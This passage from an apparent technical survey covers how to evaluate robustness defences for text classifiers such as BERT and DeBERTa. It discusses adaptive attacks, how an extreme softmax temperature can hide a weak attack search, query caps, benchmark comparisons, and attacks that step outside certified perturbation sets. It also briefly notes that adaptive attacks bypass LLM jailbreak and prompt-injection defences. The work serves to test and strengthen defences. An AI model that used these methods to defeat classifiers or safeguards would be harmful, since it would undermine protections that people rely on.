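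Attacking a complete text pipeline is easier in one respect, because greedy search needs only the output probabilities and can query $f(g(x))$ directly without a gradient. Jones and colleagues used this approach to defeat the typo corrector. If $g$ is random, the attacker can average the answers over ten repeats. With Yoo and colleagues' more query-efficient greedy search, this would take about 3,640 queries per review, roughly as many as plain greedy search needed without repeats. However, the tests of frequency-guided substitution and of rewriting by GPT-3.5 used only adversarial texts already generated against the undefended classifier.

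Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no new image defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. Tests of the thirteen defences they broke had often reused an adaptive attack from earlier work without changing it to suit the new defence. Most of the thirteen added no robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping the attack simple and including every component of the defence, especially pre-processing. In a complicated defence, one or two parts often provide all the protection, and an attack aimed at those parts is enough. They also warn about the choice of quantity that the attack maximises. In many of the original tests, a high value did not mean that the classifier was wrong, so even a perfect search would have failed. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot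 be automated. A benchmark that runs the same attacks on every defence is therefore not an adaptive evaluation, however many attacks it includes.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass large language models' defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### Confidence scores that mislead a search

Text classifiers can also look robust because their confidence scores are uninformative. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect deliberately. They took a trained classifier and divided its logits by a constant $T$, the *temperature*, before the softmax. With two labels and a lead of $m$ for the winning logit, the confidence is

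$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}.$$

Suppose a substitution cuts the lead from 4 to 3. At $T=1$, the confidence falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, so the attacker learns that the substitution helped and builds on it. At $T=0.1$, both confidences round to exactly 1 in single precision, so the attacker sees no difference and has to guess.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is highest, so the classifier gives every text the same label as before and its robust accuracy is unchanged. Accuracy under attack nevertheless rose sharply for DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. Clean accuracy was 89.0% in all three columns.

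| Attack | Ordinary (%) | Overconfident (%) | Underconfident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE (words suggested by BERT) | 31.4 | 37.7 | 31.2 |
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 54.4 | 21.0 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 59.3 | 25.2 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 20.1 | 65.6 | 32.2 |

The same thing can happen by accident. One form of adversarial training raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 20.4% to 26.7%. When Raina and colleagues added a step that rescales the gradients during training, accuracy under the attack rose to about 64%, and average confidence on clean reviews rose to 99.96%. A designer who looked only at accuracy under attack would have reported a large improvement.

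An attacker can undo the effect by choosing a temperature that returns the confidence to a normal range, then using the rescaled scores to search for errors. Rescaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so any error found this way is also an error of the original classifier. Raina and colleagues report that tuning the temperature during an attack removes nearly all of the apparent gains, and they ask that every robustness test include this step.

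There are some warning signs that a search is failing for reasons of this kind. Athalye and colleagues list five for images:

- Single-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attacker who may change the input without limit still fails sometimes.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

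The unlimited test is easy to apply to text. An attacker who may change every word to any other word can turn a positive review into a negative one, so a search that cannot change the label under those terms is broken. A defence that shows none of these signs may still score well only because the search was weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although they do not cover every case.

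### How much the attacker may spend

A fair test also needs stated limits on the attacker. Some limits define the perturbation set, such as how many words may change and which substitutes are allowed. Others restrict the search, usually by capping the number of queries, and researchers disagree about whether restricting the search is legitimate.

Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) do cap the number of queries in their benchmark, *Searching for an Effective Defender*. They argue that hardly any model stays accurate against an attacker with a huge number of queries, and that a benchmark without a cap would take too long to run. (This benchmark is separate from the masking system that Li, Song and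 Qiu published in 2022.)

The cap makes sense for a service that charges for queries or blocks users who send thousands of variants of one text, but less so if the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can search offline. It also affects which attacks appear in the results. Li and colleagues left out genetic search and particle swarm optimisation partly because both did poorly under the cap, but particle swarm optimisation was the most successful search in Yoo and colleagues' comparison, which had no cap.

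### Many defences under one protocol

Li and colleagues compared eleven defences on BERT, including a new one of their own. Before then, each designer had chosen different synonyms, query limits and shares of changeable words, so the published figures were hard to compare. The benchmark set four limits:

- An altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by a separate sentence-comparison model.
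- Each word has at most 50 substitutes.
- At most 30% of the words may change in a news item from AG's News, and at most 10% in an IMDB review.
- The number of queries is at most 50 times the number of words, or about 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review.

Three greedy attacks (TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack) were run against each finished system on 1,000 texts from each collection. They targeted the whole pipeline but were not adapted to any particular defence.

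An evaluator who uses several attacks should count a text as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Li and colleagues report accuracy separately for each of three attacks, and the lowest of these figures is an upper limit on the accuracy under all three. The table lists that lowest figure for seven of the twelve systems.

| System | AG's News, clean (%) | AG's News, lowest of three (%) | IMDB, clean (%) | IMDB, lowest of three (%) |
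|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Attacked texts added to training | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 7.4 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.2 | 90.4 | 26.5 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 21.7 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 91.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 92.3 | 18.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 39.9 |

FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that shifts the word vectors in the direction that raises the loss, without editing any words. FreeLB++, the benchmark team's version, takes more steps and drops the limit on how far the vectors may move. DNE trains on mixtures of a word's vector and those of its synonyms.

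Li and colleagues report that FreeLB++ beat all earlier defences by a large margin under TextFooler and TextBugger. On AG's News, it was 13.6 points ahead of RanMASK under TextFooler. But it did worst under BERT-Attack, and when each defence is judged by its lowest score across the three attacks, FreeLB++ leads the next-best defence by 3.2 points on AG's News and 1.4 on IMDB. With 1,000 texts, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the lead on IMDB could be chance.

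FreeLB++ was more accurate than plain BERT on clean text, unlike any of the pre-processors described earlier. But every system lost more than half of its accuracy to at least one attack on each dataset, and an attack tailored to the defence could only lower accuracy further.

The benchmark also shows that accuracy under attack depends heavily on which outputs the attacker sees. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News was 31.8% when it returned the average of its random copies' logits and 78.6% when it returned the share of votes. For RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden, the figures were 21.5% and 68.6%.

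Clean accuracy was the same whether the classifier counted votes or averaged logits, and counting votes probably did not make it much more robust. With 100 copies, a substitution that slightly lowers every copy's confidence may not change any votes. TextFooler then skips that word, as it does with an overconfident classifier. An attacker with white-box access could make random copies and use their logits to guide the search. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the logits when testing a new defence.

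SAFER's certificate, however, covers only the voting version. Each copy has one vote, so a small share of the copies can have only a small effect on the result. Logits are unbounded, so a few copies with very large logits can outweigh the rest. The 31.8% is useful for comparing defences but does not test the proof.

### A benchmark from 2025

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared eight ways of training a classifier, on more tasks and the full test sets. They attacked the classifiers with TextFooler and TextBugger at default settings. This comparison was not adaptive either, and it left out pre-processors and certified methods. Training at a temperature of 10, a defence that Raina and colleagues had proposed, gave the best results. On Rotten Tomatoes, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%, while accuracy with three kinds of adversarial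 training was between 5.4% and 10.6%.

Some of this gain may not be genuine robustness. A network trained with its logits divided by ten tends to produce logits about ten times as large, so it is extremely overconfident if they are not divided after training. The protocol Wang and Lin describe has no step that rescales the temperature before the attack. When Raina and colleagues tested the same type of model on the same reviews, overconfidence alone raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%, a gain of about the same size. They also report that training at a high temperature improves genuine robustness, so part of Wang and Lin's gain is probably real, but how much is unclear from these figures.

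Wang and Lin also added a variant in which the temperature rises with the network's uncertainty:

$$T=10+0.5\,H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the label probabilities. With two labels, entropy measured in natural logarithms is at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so $T$ always lies between 10 and 10.35. The variant scored a little higher on most comparisons (49.4% instead of 47.8% for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes). It is hard to see how such a small change in temperature could matter much, and differences between training runs could explain at least some of the improvement.

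In one study, Flooding-X, a 2022 defence that stops the training loss from falling below a set level, often did worse than no defence. For RoBERTa on SST-2, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 5.4% with Flooding-X and 7.8% without it.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tests detectors of machine-written text against 16 kinds of attack. It uses random alterations from three randomised smoothing methods, CERT-ED, RanMASK and Text-CRS, only as extra training data, without the certificates. A2T, an attack that searches against the detector, succeeded on 45.5% of texts when the detector was ordinarily fine-tuned. Its success rate was 6.2% with CERT-ED's deletions, 11.2% with RanMASK's masks and 14.3% with Text-CRS, but 50.1% with training on paraphrases. The deletions helped much less against an edit that the paper calls human obfuscation, lowering the success rate only from 18.4% to 13.6%. The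 paper's own method, which trains the detector against an attacking model, had the lowest rates, 5.1% for A2T and 0.9% for human obfuscation.

### Inside the certified set

If the proof is sound and the program implements it correctly, no attack inside the certified set can change the label. Athalye and colleagues therefore left two defences with provable claims out of their case study.

An attack is still a useful check on the program. If attack accuracy falls below certified accuracy on the same texts and the same perturbation set, there is a mistake somewhere. Jia and colleagues' networks all passed this check. Passing does not prove that the program is correct, because the attack may have missed a text that would expose a mistake.

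In randomised smoothing, both the certificates and the votes are subject to sampling error, so a single wrong label is not evidence of a fault. The evaluator has to submit the same text repeatedly and compare the error rate with the rate the proof allows.

The certificate must also describe the system that people use. Jia and colleagues deleted words outside the vocabulary from the film reviews, which is harmless as long as the attacker uses only listed substitutes. But if the same system runs on live reviews, an attacker could write "terrrible". If that string is not in the vocabulary, the system removes it, and the attacker has in effect deleted the most important word in the review. The proof is still correct, because it assumes that each word is either the original or one of its listed substitutes.

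### Outside the certified set

The mildest way for an attacker to leave the certified set is to use a different list of synonyms. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues took the attacker's list from word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart, and the defender's from ordinary word vectors. They then repeated the test with the defender using the attacker's list. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News for three defences that depend on a synonym list. ASCC, like DNE, trains on mixtures of synonyms' vectors.

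| Defence | Same list (%) | Different lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 |

Knowing the attacker's synonym list improved the defence by between 11 and 16 points, even though the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms for the words on both lists. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume the defender does not know the attacker's list, because nobody can force an attacker to use a particular one. The kind of certificate Jia and colleagues use is based on the assumption that the defender does know the list, as is SAFER's.

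A list with small gaps can still leave most attacks outside the certified set, because one unlisted word puts the whole text outside it. If a list covered 90% of the plausible substitutes and an attacker changed five words at random, all five substitutes would be on the list only 59% of the time. With ten words, it would be 35%. A real attacker can also search for unlisted substitutes instead of choosing at random.

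The benchmark did not include networks trained on interval bounds, but some evidence suggests that their protection extends beyond the certified list. In Bouri and Saoud's tests, one such network held up about equally well against three attacks that drew substitutes from different sources. These are attack results rather than certified bounds, so a stronger search might still defeat the network. Protection did not extend in this way for the typo encodings, which Charmer attacked successfully, or for a sanitiser that missed Unicode tricks its rules did not cover.

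An inserted sentence is a larger step outside the set. Consider a classifier that gives each word a score and averages the scores, with a negative average meaning a bad review. A 20-word review has an average of −0.3, and no synonym swap can raise it above zero. If the attacker adds ten words that score 0.9 each, the new average is

$$\frac{20\times(-0.3)+10\times0.9}{30}=0.1,$$

and the label flips. The certificate for the original 20 words was correct and is no help here.

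CERT-ED covers only a few insertions. Adding "My sister liked the popcorn" takes five edits, well above the median radius of two on film reviews at 90% deletion. Paraphrases need even more edits. Turning "The plot never convinced me" into "At no point did I find the plot convincing" takes nine, more than any certificate at that deletion rate can cover. Deleting more words would raise the limit, but a radius of nine edits would also include texts with the opposite meaning, as in the earlier example of "loves" and "hates".

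Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why interval bounds quickly fail when the set includes more edits. If an attacker may replace any character at any position, the interval at each position must span all characters. The resulting box contains every text of the same length, even if the attacker may make only one replacement. To certify one text, the classifier would have to give all of them the same label. Researchers therefore restrict the substitutes to a short list or, like Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, compute the intervals at a later stage of the network.

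### Whether the permitted changes keep the label

A perturbation set should contain the texts that a reader would label the same way as the original, but the sets in use omit some of these texts and include others that don't belong. Jia and colleagues' set omits "The acting was terrible" as a version of "terrible acting" because the length differs. It also allows some substitutions that change the meaning, such as "bad" to "wicked".

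Jia and colleagues took most of their list from Alzantot and colleagues, whose work they cite in its defence. In that work, volunteers' answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The substitutions illustrated by Jia and colleagues include "made" to "delivered", "films" to "movies" and "best" to "better". All three are reasonable when the only labels are positive and negative, but on a scale of one to five stars, "better" might well deserve a lower rating than "best".

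The volunteers' answers give limited support for the certified set. The volunteers judged 100 reviews that a search had altered to fool an ordinary network, and such a search stops as soon as it succeeds, often after a few changes. The certificate also covers texts in which every word with a substitute has changed at once, and the 100 reviews are not a sample of those. A better test would draw texts from the whole set, including some with as many changes as the rules allow.

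The 92.3% also needs a baseline, because readers do not always agree with the recorded label of an unaltered review. Without one, the disagreements could reflect damage from the attack, poor original labels or careless readers. Pruthi and colleagues included a baseline in their smaller check of misspellings. Readers did almost as well on altered reviews as on unaltered ones, so the typos caused little confusion.

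Automatic filters are an easier way to keep bad substitutions out. Examples are the 0.84 similarity limit in the benchmark and the limit on the number of substitutes. Li and colleagues point out that with 50 neighbours from ordinary word vectors, nothing guarantees that all 50 are synonyms. They chose 50 because longer lists hardly made the attacks more successful. A sentence-level score can also miss a change in meaning, since a long review stays similar overall when "bad" becomes "wicked". In the tests by Lan and colleagues, requiring two other language models to keep giving the correct answer cut the success rate on the main model from 69.7% to 36.6%. Without such a check, some reported successes are probably texts whose correct label has changed.

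Invalid altered texts make a classifier's accuracy under attack look too low, because the evaluator counts an error when the classifier may have been right. They are more harmful to a certificate, because a classifier that provably gives every permitted version the same label must be wrong on the invalid ones.

Suppose that 5% of the reviews in a test set have a permitted version with the opposite meaning. A classifier that always agreed with human readers would have a robust accuracy of at most 95% by the usual definition, and any network with a higher score would have to disagree with human readers on some texts. To measure this limit, people would have to read texts from the permitted set, not only the attacks that succeed, and the choice of texts matters as much as the number of readers.
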